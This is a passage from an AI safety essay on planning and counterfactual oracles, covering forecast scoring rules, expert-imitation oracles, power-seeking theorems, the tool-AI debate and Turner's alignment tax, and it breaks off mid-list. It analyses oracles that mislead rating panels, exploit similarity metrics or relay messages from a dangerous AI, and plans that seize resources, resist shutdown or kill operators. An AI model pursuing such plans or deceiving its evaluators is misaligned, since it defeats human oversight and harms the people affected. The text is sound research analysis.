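Hudson's own solution is to have two forecasters compete, with each scored on its accuracy on the chosen plan minus the other's. If they steer people to a more predictable plan, both become more accurate, so neither gains. People follow the more favourable of the two forecasts for each plan, so neither forecaster can hide a good plan alone. If one falsely gives plan A a 20% chance and the other honestly gives it 50%, people still choose A, and the dishonest forecaster's expected score is about −0.22.

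Hudson proves that this arrangement is quasi-strictly proper and that any symmetric rule with that property must be zero-sum. The proofs assume that both forecasters know the true probabilities.

Hudson also tested the idea in a toy environment with eight actions and eight outcomes, where the forecaster could learn during training from its influence on the decision. A forecaster trained alone became more accurate about the chosen action but less accurate about actions in general, and the decision maker's results stopped improving early. Forecasters trained against a copy of themselves became more accurate about both, and the decision maker did better.

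*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) avoids the problem by scoring forecasts of an observable proxy for each plan's result. For example, the oracle could forecast what independent dairy economists will say about every plan on the list. The economists can assess plans that nobody tries, so the cooperative's choice doesn't affect the score. The forecasts are then only as informative as the economists' opinions.

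### Honest forecasts and the highest number

Suppose one of the neutral repairs works perfectly and the oracle's forecasts are honest. The cooperative now chooses

a* = the plan a on the list with the highest Q(success | a)

where Q is the oracle's forecast. It buys the two processors, just as the Scientist AI's scaffold would advise if it kept the plan with the highest estimate. No part of this arrangement wants the buyout, but together the forecasts and the rule form a planner. From these three plans, it picks the same one as an oracle rewarded for the price of milk.

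Better incentives for honesty can make the buyout more likely. Under the logarithmic score, a lone forecaster would prefer the cold store, because 35% is further from 50% than either of the other figures. It would give falsely low forecasts for the other two plans, and the cooperative would end up with the mildest of the three by accident. Honest forecasts let the members find the most effective plan, the buyout, which closes off the farmers' competition.

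The combination excludes steps that only an oracle with a stake would add. For example, the oracle cannot propose bribing the clerk if nobody has listed that step. But if someone has listed it, and success means a higher recorded price, an honest forecast may rank the bribe first.

People who write and read the list themselves can also reject the buyout, but this becomes harder as the list grows. Hudson shows that people can find the best plan by repeatedly splitting the list in half, asking for forecasts about each half, and discarding the worse half. With a million plans, this takes about 20 comparisons. In another version, the oracle first predicts which plan people will choose, and they compare that plan with all the rest at once. Both versions preserve the incentives for honesty, but people may never look at most of the plans they reject or at milder versions of the one they choose.

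Short lists have a different weakness, because a forecast can influence the details they leave open. Hudson gives the example of a professor choosing where to have lunch. If the options are restaurants and not dishes, a forecast that the professor won't enjoy a restaurant may lead the professor to order something cheap there, which makes the forecast come true. Similarly, if the cooperative lists "launch a joint brand" without a budget, the forecast may influence how much it spends. A more detailed list reduces this influence but makes the search larger.

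An entry in *Contest* called "Superintelligent Agents" deliberately turns the combination into an agent. A committee asks the oracle what would happen if the next action were X, and does the same for several actions. The committee then asks the oracle what it, the committee, would recommend if it knew those predictions, and a machine carries out the recommendation. During an erasure, people actually do X, or the committee meets, so that the oracle has something to predict. According to a later comment, the main difference between this and a human reading the advice and acting on it is speed.

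### Rating the plan before anyone tries it

People can also judge a plan without waiting for results, as the overseer does in MONA. For a counterfactual oracle, this means relaxing the rule that nobody reads an erased answer. A panel in a closed room could read the plan, give it a rating A(o), and destroy it, so that

R = I_E · A(o)

As with BoMAI, nothing that happens outside the room affects the reward, so the oracle has no incentive to influence the outside world. But it can have an incentive to mislead the panel, because a misleading plan can earn more than an honest one if the panel doesn't notice.

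In Armstrong and O'Rourke's funding example, people's judgement can be entirely subjective, but they make it after the projects have run, so they have some evidence beyond the oracle's words. A panel rating an untried plan has only the plan and what its members already know.

Like the engineers who rated the city's water plan, the panel can mark a plan down for harms that U leaves out. Suppose it gives one point for every ten percentage points of estimated success. The buyout gets 6, the joint brand 4 and the cold store 3.5. If the panel also deducts three points for eliminating the valley's competition, the buyout falls to 3 and the joint brand scores highest, so the oracle does best by recommending the brand unless it can disguise the buyout. A panel made up only of farmers who would profit from the buyout might not deduct anything.

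### Predicting what an expert would write

The oracle doesn't have to propose a plan of its own at all. The cooperative could name an expert, such as a retired dairy manager, and ask what plan the manager would write. After an erasure, the manager writes a plan h without seeing the oracle's, and a machine measures how similar the two are:

R = I_E · similarity(o, h)

The oracle's answer has no effect on h, so the original guarantee holds as it does for a share price. *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest* reports that the best suggestions for counterfactual oracles had this form, with the oracle asked what people would have achieved if they had done some difficult work themselves. Armstrong, who graded the entries, found Wei Dai's suggestions of this kind the most useful. One entry in *Contest* proposes having the oracle predict the most highly rated posts on an AI safety forum over some future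 period. In another, people commit to spending a week observing events and then writing the most useful message they can to their past selves, and the oracle has to predict that message.

According to the forum entry, an oracle scored by similarity might exploit flaws in the program that compares texts, and the operators might then have to fall back on a simpler measure. A crude measure may also reward an answer that blends different recommendations. If the manager has a 60% chance of recommending a brand and a 40% chance of recommending a cold store, the answer with the highest expected similarity could be half of each, which the manager would never write.

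A plan of this kind contains a buyout only if the expert, here the manager, would have recommended one. The manager might decide against it because they know the families who own the other processors, or because they expect the valley's farmers to need those processors again one day. The oracle gets no reward for improving on the manager's chance of success, so it has no reason to add acquisitions that the manager wouldn't. For the same reason, the plan will be only as good as the manager's.

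Another entry aims to get better plans by letting the person who writes the answer during an erasure consult the oracle on smaller questions. Commenters disagreed about whether the oracle would then have an incentive to distort its answers to those questions to make the main answer easier to predict.

The expert also has to be writing in a safe world. If the forecast covers several years, somebody may build a dangerous AI in the meantime, and it could write the documents that the oracle is predicting. One commenter on *Contest* worried that such an AI could influence people even earlier if they relayed messages through a series of oracles. A suggested precaution is to stop using oracles for N days whenever an oracle that predicts N days ahead has an erasure. This breaks the chain, but the last oracle can still pass on whatever the AI wrote within the N days that oracle predicts.

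| Method | What goes in | What earns reward | Does the original guarantee survive? | Does it favour convergent steps? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry out the plan in erased cases | The oracle's plan | The real result | No, because the plan changes the world that determines the reward | Yes, including steps that benefit only the oracle |
| Run the plan in a simulation | The oracle's plan and a simulator | The simulated result | Yes, if the plan can't tamper with the simulator | Yes, wherever they raise the simulated score |
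| Forecast each listed plan and take the best | A list that people write | Accuracy about the plan that people try | Yes, if people draw the plan to test at random during erasures | The reward doesn't, but choosing the highest forecast does |
| Rate the plan before anyone tries it | The oracle's plan and a panel | The panel's rating | Only for the world outside the panel's room | Yes, unless the panel marks them down |
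| Predict what an expert would write | The expert's name and the question | Similarity to the expert's plan | Yes, if the expert never sees the answer and the oracle can't fool the similarity measure | Only as far as the expert does |

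## Why the highest-scoring plan acquires resources

Most ways of scoring a plan favour instrumentally convergent steps wherever those steps raise the score. A made-up example shows how easily this can happen and how extreme the steps can be.

A health ministry with one laboratory asks an oracle for the plan most likely to produce a vaccine within T years. Each laboratory that does research has a 5% chance of finding the vaccine in any given year. The ministry can instead spend a year on expansion, which doubles the number of laboratories but leaves no time for research. It is better to expand early than late, because the new laboratories then have longer to work. So the only choice left is k, the number of years of expansion before research begins. After those years, the ministry has 2^k laboratories and T − k years to use them. Its chance of success is

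P(k) = 1 − 0.95^(2^k · (T − k))

With a deadline of ten years, some of the possible plans compare as follows:

| Years of expansion | Laboratories | Laboratory-years of research | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 2 | 18 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 8 | 56 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 16 | 96 | 0.993 |
| 5 | 32 | 160 | 0.9997 |
| 8 | 256 | 512 | 0.999999999996 |
| 9 | 512 | 512 | 0.999999999996 |

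The best plans spend the first eight or nine years on expansion and the last one or two on research. Another year of expansion doubles the number of laboratories but leaves one less year for research, so it raises the chance of success whenever more than two years remain. If the ministry has two years to produce the vaccine, expanding for the first makes no difference, and if it has only one, expansion is useless.

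This formula includes the plan horizon, T, but not the oracle's reward horizon. As with the city's water plan, rewarding the oracle within minutes would not change its best answer.

The difficulty of the research doesn't affect the choice either, because the plan with the most laboratory-years has the highest chance of success whatever each laboratory's chance is. If each laboratory had a 50% chance a year, a ministry that never expanded would succeed 99.9% of the time, but the highest-scoring plan would still build at least 256 laboratories first.

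The last three years of expansion take the ministry from 32 laboratories to 256 but add less than 0.0003 to its chance of success, because with 32 it already fails only about once in 3,700 attempts. A ministry that accepted a 99% chance could stop at 16. The best plan would also stop at 16 if the score fell by 0.001 for each laboratory. But this penalty would have to exceed about 0.2 per laboratory before the best plan involved no expansion.

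The example overstates the benefit of expansion, since real laboratories don't double every year and a country soon runs out of virologists. It also doesn't specify where the laboratories come from. The ministry might train new scientists or take over laboratories that are working on something else.

### Resources that pay for themselves

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, prove a more general result about when taking resources is worthwhile. The result suits planning questions well because it concerns a single fixed goal. They model a universe made of separate regions. At each step, an agent divides its resources among the regions and acts in each one, and the resources it commits to a region determine what it can do there. The agent scores the final state of each region separately and adds up the scores.

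They call a strategy within one region a "cheap lunch" if it returns all the resources it borrows and at some point yields extra. Building solar panels is an example, because the panels cost energy at first but later pay it back. Consider a region whose best and worst states differ in value by Δ. Let u be the highest value the agent can achieve everywhere else without resources from that region. Let b be a strategy for everywhere else that uses the proceeds of a cheap lunch in the region. If

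U(b) > u + Δ

then every optimal strategy extracts resources from the region. The proof is short. A strategy that leaves the region alone can achieve at most u elsewhere, plus the value of the region's best state. Strategy b does better than that even if the cheap lunch leaves the region in its worst state.

The vaccine example fits this loosely. Suppose the ministry can double its laboratories once on its own, but can double them again only by converting two malaria laboratories. One doubling gives a 0.60 chance of success and two give 0.81. If the score ignores malaria, Δ is zero and the best plan converts the malaria laboratories. The best plan also converts them if the worst damage to malaria research would lower the score by 0.1. If that damage would lower the score by 0.3, the condition fails and the best plan may leave the malaria laboratories alone.

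Giving a region some value doesn't guarantee that the agent will leave it as it is. Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a toy universe of bits, in which the agent wants as many bits as possible set to 1 and gives each region's bits a weight. The agent can permanently burn a bit to gain one unit of energy, and flipping a bit uses one unit. If a region has zero weight and enough bits elsewhere need flipping, the agent burns all of the region's bits or all but one. If the region has a positive weight, it sets some of the bits to 1 and may burn others, until at most one 0 remains. People who lived there and liked a particular pattern of 0s and 1s would probably lose it either way. Similarly, a ministry that added the number of malaria patients treated to its score would protect that number, but nothing else about the malaria laboratories.

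In the model, an agent trades with people only as long as trade brings in more than taking resources by force or other means. So the ministry's best plan might be to hire the malaria researchers on good terms, or to requisition their buildings if that is legal and quicker. Plentiful resources elsewhere don't protect a region either, because the agent can use both. These results count against some critics' argument that powerful agents would trade with people, or would leave them alone because resources are plentiful elsewhere.

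The model assumes an agent that knows what every action will do and always finds the best strategy, so Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that it may reveal little about which strategies a limited algorithm would find. For an oracle, the theorem describes the highest-scoring plan, which a real oracle might not find. They also acknowledge that the model handles self-preservation awkwardly, because it places the agent outside the universe it acts on. This matters less for a written plan, since people carry it out.

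### Counting over many goals

The best-known theorems about power concern agents whose goals are unknown. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, study an agent that moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward in each. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future matters, so that a reward t steps ahead counts γ^t times as much as an immediate one. They define the power of a state s as

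POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) · 𝔼[V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here R is a reward function picked at random, and V*_R(s, γ) is the largest discounted total reward the agent can collect from s onwards. The definition subtracts R(s), the reward for s itself, because the agent is already in s and can't influence that reward. The factor (1 − γ)/γ keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. Power in this sense is the agent's average ability to achieve different goals.

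For example, suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A state the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. If the agent can either stay or move permanently to one other state, the starting state has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

The power of a state depends on which reward functions we consider likely, so the theorems use a count that works whichever ones we choose. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates the count with a simplified version of the video game Pac-Man. Pac-Man can die immediately, or survive and end up with either a cherry or an apple. Suppose the three outcomes have values of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. There are six possible orders, and death has the highest value in two of them. Survival is best in the other four because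 it can lead to either of two outcomes.

Turner and colleagues apply the same kind of count to whole sequences of states. Their results depend on the discount factor:

- At γ = 0, only the next state matters, so having more options after it gives an action no advantage.
- Some of their results hold for every γ, but only in environments where one action's options contain an exact copy of another's. They describe this condition as hard to satisfy.
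- Their broader results are for γ = 1, where the agent cares only about its average reward in the long run. Most arrangements of the rewards then favour avoiding shutdown, since an agent that shuts down stays in one state for ever, while an agent that keeps running can settle in many others.

None of these theorems is about resources. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others when γ is close to 1. They mention a precedent in economics, turnpike theory, which studies how certain paths of accumulation tend to be optimal.

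An agent with a discount factor of γ = 0 is myopic, but a myopic oracle may still recommend gaining options because the ministry's score depends on what happens by the tenth year.

Turner and Tadepalli show that the argument requires only a retargetable decision procedure, meaning one whose chosen outcome changes when people change its settings, and not an optimal agent. Suppose each setting that leads to the small set of outcomes A has n rearranged versions that lead to the larger set B, with no version counted twice. Then at least n times as many settings lead to B as to A. A procedure can meet this condition without having goals. For example, it might take a number from 1 to 6 and choose A if the number is 1 and B otherwise. A procedure that always chooses A doesn't meet the condition, because changing its settings never leads to B.

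Turner and Tadepalli apply this to Montezuma's Revenge, a video game that begins in a single room. Far more final screens are possible after 1,000 steps if the player leaves the room. A planner that picks the highest-value final screen will therefore leave under most assignments of values to screens. DQN, an early learning algorithm, could never find its way out of the room, so no reward could make it go elsewhere. They speculate that more impressive algorithms will generally be easier to retarget.

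It also matters whether people can retarget the procedure's immediate actions or its final outcomes. Suppose the player must climb down a ladder at the start of the game to survive. If the settings determine only which of the five possible first moves the procedure makes, most settings will lead to one of the other four moves, and the player will die. If the settings determine the final outcome, most of them will lead to survival, because most outcomes require it.

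An oracle that answers planning questions is of the second kind. Its users retarget it with every question, usually by naming a result. Over thousands of questions, we would expect many of its plans to begin by gaining money, staff or permission, because these help achieve many different results. However, the theorem counts every rearrangement of the values equally, and people's questions are not spread evenly over them.

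### One stated goal

The ministry has only one goal, so it can't tell from a count over many goals whether its best plan acquires resources. Turner and colleagues point out that their results also apply when the reward function is known. But the count then covers rearrangements of that function, such as one that gives an empty warehouse the value of a finished vaccine. Most of these rearrangements favour keeping options open, but the ministry's actual reward function may not be among them.

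Thorstad argues similarly that agents act on the values they have, not on rearrangements of them. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these values would produce a robber, but that doesn't mean Thorstad could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder creates many more rearrangements that favour crime without making crime any more likely. Likewise, an agent that gives shutdown its highest value will shut down, even if most rearrangements of its values would make it resist. Turner and colleagues accept that designers try to specify good reward functions, but think it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking.

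Thorstad also shows that the count can easily be made to favour something harmless, by replacing the shutdown state with a large network of states called Dreamland. An agent that enters Dreamland can move freely between its states but can never leave, and it does nothing there but count sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most arrangements of the rewards favour going there. We could accept this conclusion, and then Dreamland offers an easy way to make agents harmless. Or we could reply that a sensible agent would see all the sheep-counting states as much the same, but then counting states is a poor guide to behaviour.

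These objections seem right, and they apply to plans as well. The count alone doesn't show that the ministry's best plan involves expansion. But the ministry doesn't need the count, because it can use the formula for P(k) to get the answer for its own goal. Dreamland adds nothing to a plan scored on vaccines, since counting sheep doesn't produce one. Knowing the goal can settle the question either way. Expansion is clearly best with a ten-year deadline and clearly useless with a one-year deadline.

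A case from Tarsney shows why we often can't rank options by power until we know the goal. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. The first option lets the agent rule out one outcome of its choice and leaves the other nine equally likely. The second lets it give one outcome of its choice a probability of 1/4 and leaves the others at 1/12 each.

An agent that wants only to avoid one particular outcome prefers the first option, which rules that outcome out completely. An agent that wants only one particular outcome prefers the second, because 1/4 is better than 1/9. No ranking by power can predict both choices. If only a vaccine by the deadline counts as success, the ministry is like the second agent, so it can rank the two options even though an observer who didn't know its goal couldn't.

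### The cost of acquiring resources

Like Thorstad, Gallow distinguishes in *Instrumental Divergence* between the claim that resources would be useful and the claim that agents would pursue them, but Gallow stresses what agents must give up to get them. Gallow, a philosopher, would find it useful to be a billionaire but isn't likely to try, because it would take time that Gallow values more than the money. An AI whose only goal is to fetch a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to develop advanced technology or hoard resources first, because that would delay the milk.

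To test the second claim, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are random. Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two acts. But Gallow finds that when she has more options, or makes several decisions in sequence, she tends to favour acts that leave less to chance, acts that give her more choices later and, in many simple cases, acts that preserve her present desires. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, new technology or resources.

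Even the bias towards more choices can work against survival. In one of Gallow's examples, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or she can play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If she survives, she faces the same decision again. Depending on how she plans ahead, random desires can make her much more likely to play, because most possible plans involve playing at least once.

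Gallow is right that acquisition can be useful without being worthwhile. But its usefulness comes much closer to making it worthwhile when a plan is scored by its chance of reaching a stated goal, because the score already accounts for any delay or risk that acquisition adds. In the vaccine example, each year of expansion takes a year away from research, and the formula subtracts that year. An oracle asked for milk as soon as possible would leave out the hoarding, while one asked for a vaccine within ten years would recommend expanding first.

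The score leaves out drawbacks that don't reduce the plan's chance of success. Gallow can weigh becoming a billionaire against a pleasant life, but the plan's score would be the same however much the ministry's officials disliked running 256 laboratories.

Gallow's argument also relies on letting Sia care about how she reaches an outcome. An agent that wants to calculate digits of π might not want to interrupt its calculations to seize resources, even if the resources would help. Gallow considers such preferences more realistic than caring only about results. But someone who asks a planning question usually specifies only a result. If the request is for a vaccine within ten years, every history that ends with a vaccine in time counts as equally good, whether the ministry trained new scientists or took them from other projects, unless the asker adds a preference about the method.

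Tarsney is more sympathetic to the idea that power attracts agents with almost any goal. He compares two positions by the "lotteries" they make available, meaning the probability distributions over final outcomes that an agent can bring about. If one position offers every lottery the other does and some more, an agent with a random goal is more likely than not to prefer it. If it extends the agent's options in every direction, practically every agent will prefer it. Tarsney suggests that all-purpose resources such as money, energy and computing power come close to the second case.

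The second result holds for each goal that favours some outcomes over others, so it doesn't depend on a count of goals, and it covers a stated goal as well. It implies that an agent would accept at least a small risk of a bad outcome to gain that much power.

However, Tarsney concedes that real choices rarely meet these conditions, because most actions rule something out. If the ministry expands for a year, it can no longer do ten years of research. Expanding improves its chance of finding a vaccine by the deadline only if enough time remains afterwards. Whether a stated goal favours acquisition therefore depends mainly on how long the resources take to make up for the time spent acquiring them.

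### How much the plan takes

None of this shows that a plan would take a dangerous amount of resources. Thorstad (2024) raises this objection to Benson-Tilsen and Soares in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*. Thorstad accepts that an agent with no concern for people would treat them badly, and that even a good agent will sometimes move resources from one region to another, but denies that the Benson-Tilsen and Soares model gives any reason to expect an agent to take enough to permanently disempower humanity. In the universe of bits, the designers presumably set the weights. If they gave a high weight to the region where people live, the agent would prefer to move resources into it.

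The person or institution asking a planning question sets the weights. If a ministry asks for a vaccine within ten years and the oracle scores plans on that question alone, malaria research, regional hospitals and the independence of universities all have a weight of zero. Thorstad's reply therefore works only if the asker includes these other concerns or the oracle supplies them. A careful official could list the most important ones, but would probably not think of everything a ten-year plan might affect.

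The vaccine example partly supports Thorstad. A ministry with 256 laboratories is far from ruling the world, and its last few years of expansion have almost no benefit. But exact maximisation includes any step that raises the chance of success, however slightly. Under the highest-scoring plan, the ministry keeps expanding until two years or less remain, so the amount it takes depends on the deadline and on what is within reach, and hardly at all on what the vaccine needs. If the ministry could also raise the chance of success by one in a trillion by taking over foreign laboratories or overriding the courts, the plan would include doing so.

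Gaining resources doesn't always take power away from others. Tarsney gives the example of friends ordering a pizza, all so accommodating that any of them could choose the toppings. Each has complete power over the pizza without taking any from the others. Such cases are less likely when people want different things. Training new virologists takes little from anyone, but converting the malaria laboratories takes something malaria patients need. The formula for P(k) counts both simply as laboratories, so the highest-scoring plan uses whichever source is quicker.

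Thorstad's other main objection is that these models describe agents that are clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to see why they shouldn't. In an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, which Thorstad discusses, a system told to cure cancer as quickly as possible gives every living person tumours to speed up its trials. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, what it would do with the same goal if it were superintelligent. It listed sensible strategies and, when asked about infecting everyone, refused on the grounds that its aim would be to save lives without causing unnecessary harm.

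This objection does apply to plans, because it challenges the assumption that an oracle will choose the plan with the highest chance of success. GPT-4o's answer evidently reflected considerations that the question left out. But infecting everyone is an extreme case, and a model that rejects it might still recommend 256 laboratories, which seems ambitious but not immoral. GPT-4o was also responding to one proposal at a time, whereas an oracle that searches thousands of plans for the highest score may find harmful ones that nobody thought to ask about. The ministry could get a plan for 16 laboratories or one for 256 from the same list, depending on the selection rule. In later work, Turner asks how much of the danger comes from that rule.

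## Is the danger in the plans available or in how one is chosen?

Some AI safety researchers argue that a safe oracle can still produce dangerous plans, because almost any plan that would achieve a very hard goal is dangerous, whoever or whatever wrote it. Turner replies that the danger can't come from the plans alone, because something has to pick one of them. The dispute goes back to a proposal for AI systems that have no goals of their own and only make suggestions.

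### Tool AI

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, accused the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), of neglecting "tool AI". A forum post, *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, reprints that part of his criticism. According to *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, he had apparently introduced the idea the year before.

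Karnofsky's model for a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes, shows the driver the best one and lets the driver ask for another. In his account, tools and agents both calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool explains it to the user, along with its likely results and other actions that scored well. Karnofsky saw no reason to expect a tool's explanation to be deceptive, because a tool doesn't want anything.

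Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, answered in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). He called the proposal a "planning Oracle" and argued that it would look much like an agent on the inside, since both would need to model the world, work out what the user wants and search for good plans. The oracle's explanation might not help much. If it says that a certain DNA sequence will produce a protein that cures cancer, people can't check that the protein will fold as promised.

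In another of his examples, taken from a commenter, a patient asks the oracle for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The oracle reports that death is certain and close, because it predicts that the patient will then commit suicide, which ends the disease at no cost. A consequence-blind oracle wouldn't give this answer, since it doesn't choose its answers by how people will react to them. But it could still recommend the DNA sequence.

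Karnofsky's first instruction is a selection rule, and it stays the same when an agent is turned into a tool. If the rule is to maximise the chance of success, the tool displays the same plan that the agent would have carried out. The main protection is that the user can refuse the plan.

Yudkowsky also pointed out that no real system would follow this rule exactly. Google Maps doesn't check every route, and there is still no practical way to calculate the shortest solution for every position of a Rubik's Cube, even though we can easily count the moves in any given solution. He wrote that, on a general problem, an AI will at best find a good answer that depends on both its goal and which answers its algorithm can easily generate. This point fits Turner's later argument better than Yudkowsky's own.

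### Plans without a planner

Nine years later, in September 2021, Ngo and Yudkowsky returned to the subject in an online dialogue. Ngo asked about a system that only writes plans down for people to look at. Yudkowsky asked how it would select those plans. He argued that if an AI designs microscopic machines, it makes no obvious difference to safety whether the AI sends the DNA sequences to a laboratory itself or people retype them into an email.

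He suggested imagining a broken time machine that outputs whatever will lead to more paperclips. The machine has no mind or motives, but if killing its programmers would lead to more paperclips, its output will cause their deaths. He concluded that "the danger is in the territory itself", meaning that it comes from facts about what works.

Ngo then described a planner similar to a counterfactual oracle, which takes a hypothetical situation and writes a plan that would work there. Yudkowsky accepted that such a planner might be noticeably less dangerous, because it wouldn't be optimising the real world. But a plan that would kill its operators in the hypothetical situation might also kill them in the real one. This is a serious problem for counterfactual oracles, because the world where nobody reads the answer is supposed to be almost identical to the world where people use it.

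Ngo also hoped that training could produce systems that spend 99% of their effort on the problem and 1% on manipulating people. Yudkowsky thought a system that designs microscopic machines would be lethal if it spent 1% of its time on how to kill its operators. Consequence-blindness would deal with the manipulation, but it wouldn't help if the microscopic machines that do the job best are dangerous.

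*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a forum post, paraphrases a conversation in which the alignment researcher John Wentworth applies this argument to an oracle. His example is a list of every possible plan for curing cancer, ranked by how likely each is to work. According to Wentworth, most of the plans that might work acquire resources, and most ways of acquiring resources conflict with human values. Specifying what people care about takes much more information than specifying a plan that pursues its goal by whatever works. No agent is involved and nobody has chosen a plan yet, but an honest oracle asked for one would probably give a plan that acquires resources in a way that conflicts with human values.

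In a comment on the post, Nate Soares, who moderated the dialogue between Ngo and Yudkowsky, adds that nobody can write out a full plan for a large and unpredictable problem. A research plan would need a branch for every possible result of every experiment. An oracle could instead:

- find no plan;
- run out of time or memory;
- recommend building a system that reasons about events as they happen;
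- ask for a stream of observations and recommend one step at a time.

An oracle that recommends building another system is useless, because people then have to make that system safe. One that recommends one step at a time is useless too, because people have to make the oracle itself safe in a role much like an agent's. Soares allows that fast trial and error might cure cancer without either approach.

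### A random plan that works

Rob Bensinger gave the argument its most explicit form in MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023). His example of a very hard goal is fast whole-brain emulation, which means simulating a human brain on a computer at high speed. We can set out his argument as follows:

1. Reaching such a goal usually takes so much knowledge and technology that whoever reaches it could also do many other dangerous things.
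2. A plan is more likely to succeed if it also gathers as many resources as possible and eliminates potential threats.
3. People's bodies, and the food, water and air they need, are resources. People are also a potential threat, because they could build a rival AI with a different plan.
4. So if we picked a plan at random from all those that would succeed, weighted by length, carrying it out would very probably kill everyone.
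5. Current methods of building AI lead to systems whose plans resemble this random pick more than they resemble the plans of a civilisation of brilliant people.
6. So an AI that can reach such a goal will probably produce a plan that kills everyone, unless its builders find a way to restrict it to safer plans.

Weighting plans by length presumably makes shorter plans more likely to be picked. Suppose each extra bit in a plan's description halves its weight. If a ruthless plan takes 1,000 bits and a version that protects people takes 1,020, the ruthless plan is about a million times as likely to be picked. This is one way to make Wentworth's point about the complexity of human values precise.

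Knowing that a plan succeeds also changes the odds. Let w(p) be the chance of picking plan p before we know whether it works, and let s(p) be its chance of success. Then

Pr(p | success) ∝ w(p) · s(p)

In the vaccine example, a ministry that never expands has a 40% chance of success, and one that expands for eight years is almost certain to succeed. Suppose a planner proposes no expansion 99 times in 100 and eight years of expansion once. Plans with eight years of expansion then make up 1% of all proposals and about 2.5% of those that succeed.

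If the research were much harder, so that each laboratory had a 0.01% chance of success a year instead of 5%, the plan without expansion would succeed about once in 1,000 attempts and the plan with expansion about once in 20. Expansion would then make up about a third of the successes. Difficulty didn't change which plan scored highest, but it greatly changes how often sampling from the successful plans produces expansion. Bensinger is therefore right to restrict the claim to very hard goals. The result also depends on how often the planner proposes expansion. If it did so only once in a million times, expansion would be rare even among the successes.

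### The alignment tax

Bensinger claims that most *plans* that achieve a hard goal are dangerous. Turner replies that this is different from instrumental convergence, which is about what most *goals* favour, and calls it success-conditioned convergence. Bensinger's claim is more relevant to planning questions, because the person asking has already stated the goal.

Turner's main objection is that "most plans" means nothing without a probability for each plan, and assigning those probabilities, for example by plan length, requires an assumption about how an AI finds and selects plans. An AI that is averse to lying will choose different plans from one that hates people, even if both have the same goal in the same world.

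Turner then separates what the world determines from what the selection rule determines. One possible rule is to pick the plan with the highest chance of success. Another is to pick the plan with the highest chance of success among those that are safe. The difference is the alignment tax:

tax = max s(p) over all plans − max s(p) over safe plans

Choosing the best safe plan instead of the best plan overall lowers the chance of success by an amount that depends on the problem, but whether the safe plan is chosen depends on the selection rule. In the vaccine example with the original 5% chance, suppose that a safe plan can use at most 16 laboratories. The best safe plan then succeeds 99.3% of the time, about 0.7 percentage points less than the best plan overall. If only a plan without expansion is safe, the difference is 60 points. In the harder version, a limit of 16 laboratories cuts the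 chance of success from about 5% to about 1%.

The danger is in the task when no safe plan can succeed, because anyone who pursues the goal creates the danger. Turner's example is the goal of torturing everyone forever. If safe plans are easy to find and work just as well as the others, any danger comes from the rule for selecting a plan. Most goals lie between these extremes, and the chosen plan then depends on both the task and the selection rule.

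This is a good answer to Wentworth and Yudkowsky where they suggest that the danger exists before anyone chooses a plan. It is less damaging to Bensinger, who doesn't rely on the count of plans alone. He argues separately that AI systems will resemble a random pick, and that a safe AI would need machinery that samples from a much narrower set of plans. He thinks humans have such machinery but training on human writing won't reproduce it, since a system can model people without being like them, just as a weather model isn't like a cloud.

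The argument depends most on this part, which is also the least secure. In a forum discussion of *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, a commenter objects that training is closer to picking at random from simple networks that do well on the training data. Such a network could easily produce plans quite unlike a random successful plan, especially if it was trained on human writing. Turner does accept as a reasonable conjecture the weaker claim that optimising hard for success may tend to produce AI systems that select dangerous plans, partly because so many of the available plans are dangerous.

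### Gas in two containers

A commenter on Turner's argument defended the use of counting with an example. Two equal containers of gas are joined by an open sliding door. Somebody closes the door, and neither side ends up with more than 55% of the particles. A good first explanation is that very few arrangements of the particles put more than 55% on one side. This explanation is still good even though a device could, in principle, track every particle and open and close the door at the right moments to trap more on one side. Similarly, if most programs that lead to whole-brain emulation would kill everyone, that might explain quite well why a particular program did.

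The explanation works because the number of particles is enormous and nothing sorts them. With 100 particles, the chance that a given side has more than 55 of them is about 14%. With 10,000 particles, the chance that it has more than 5,500 is less than 1 in 10²². These figures would not apply if a device sorted the particles.

Turner partly disagreed with the commenter, saying that even if the claim about programs is true, it is wrong to blame the programs *instead of* the way we pick them. How much the selection matters depends on the task and its alignment tax. The commenter accepted that an AI might be unlike the gas, and thought neither side had yet given a good argument about this.

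The commenter seems right that the matter is open, but the comparison is weaker for an oracle than for a random program. An oracle's developers train it on particular data and reward particular answers, and both affect which plans it is likely to produce. The count would explain the danger well only if these choices had little effect on whether the plans were dangerous.

### Where the argument starts to hold

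Ngo's response to the Wentworth dialogue was to replace "cure cancer" with other tasks:

- win a chess game against a grandmaster;
- write a poem as good as Shakespeare's;
- solve the Riemann hypothesis;
- found a billion-dollar company;
- found a ten-trillion-dollar company;
- take over the USA;
- solve the alignment problem;
- take over the galaxy.

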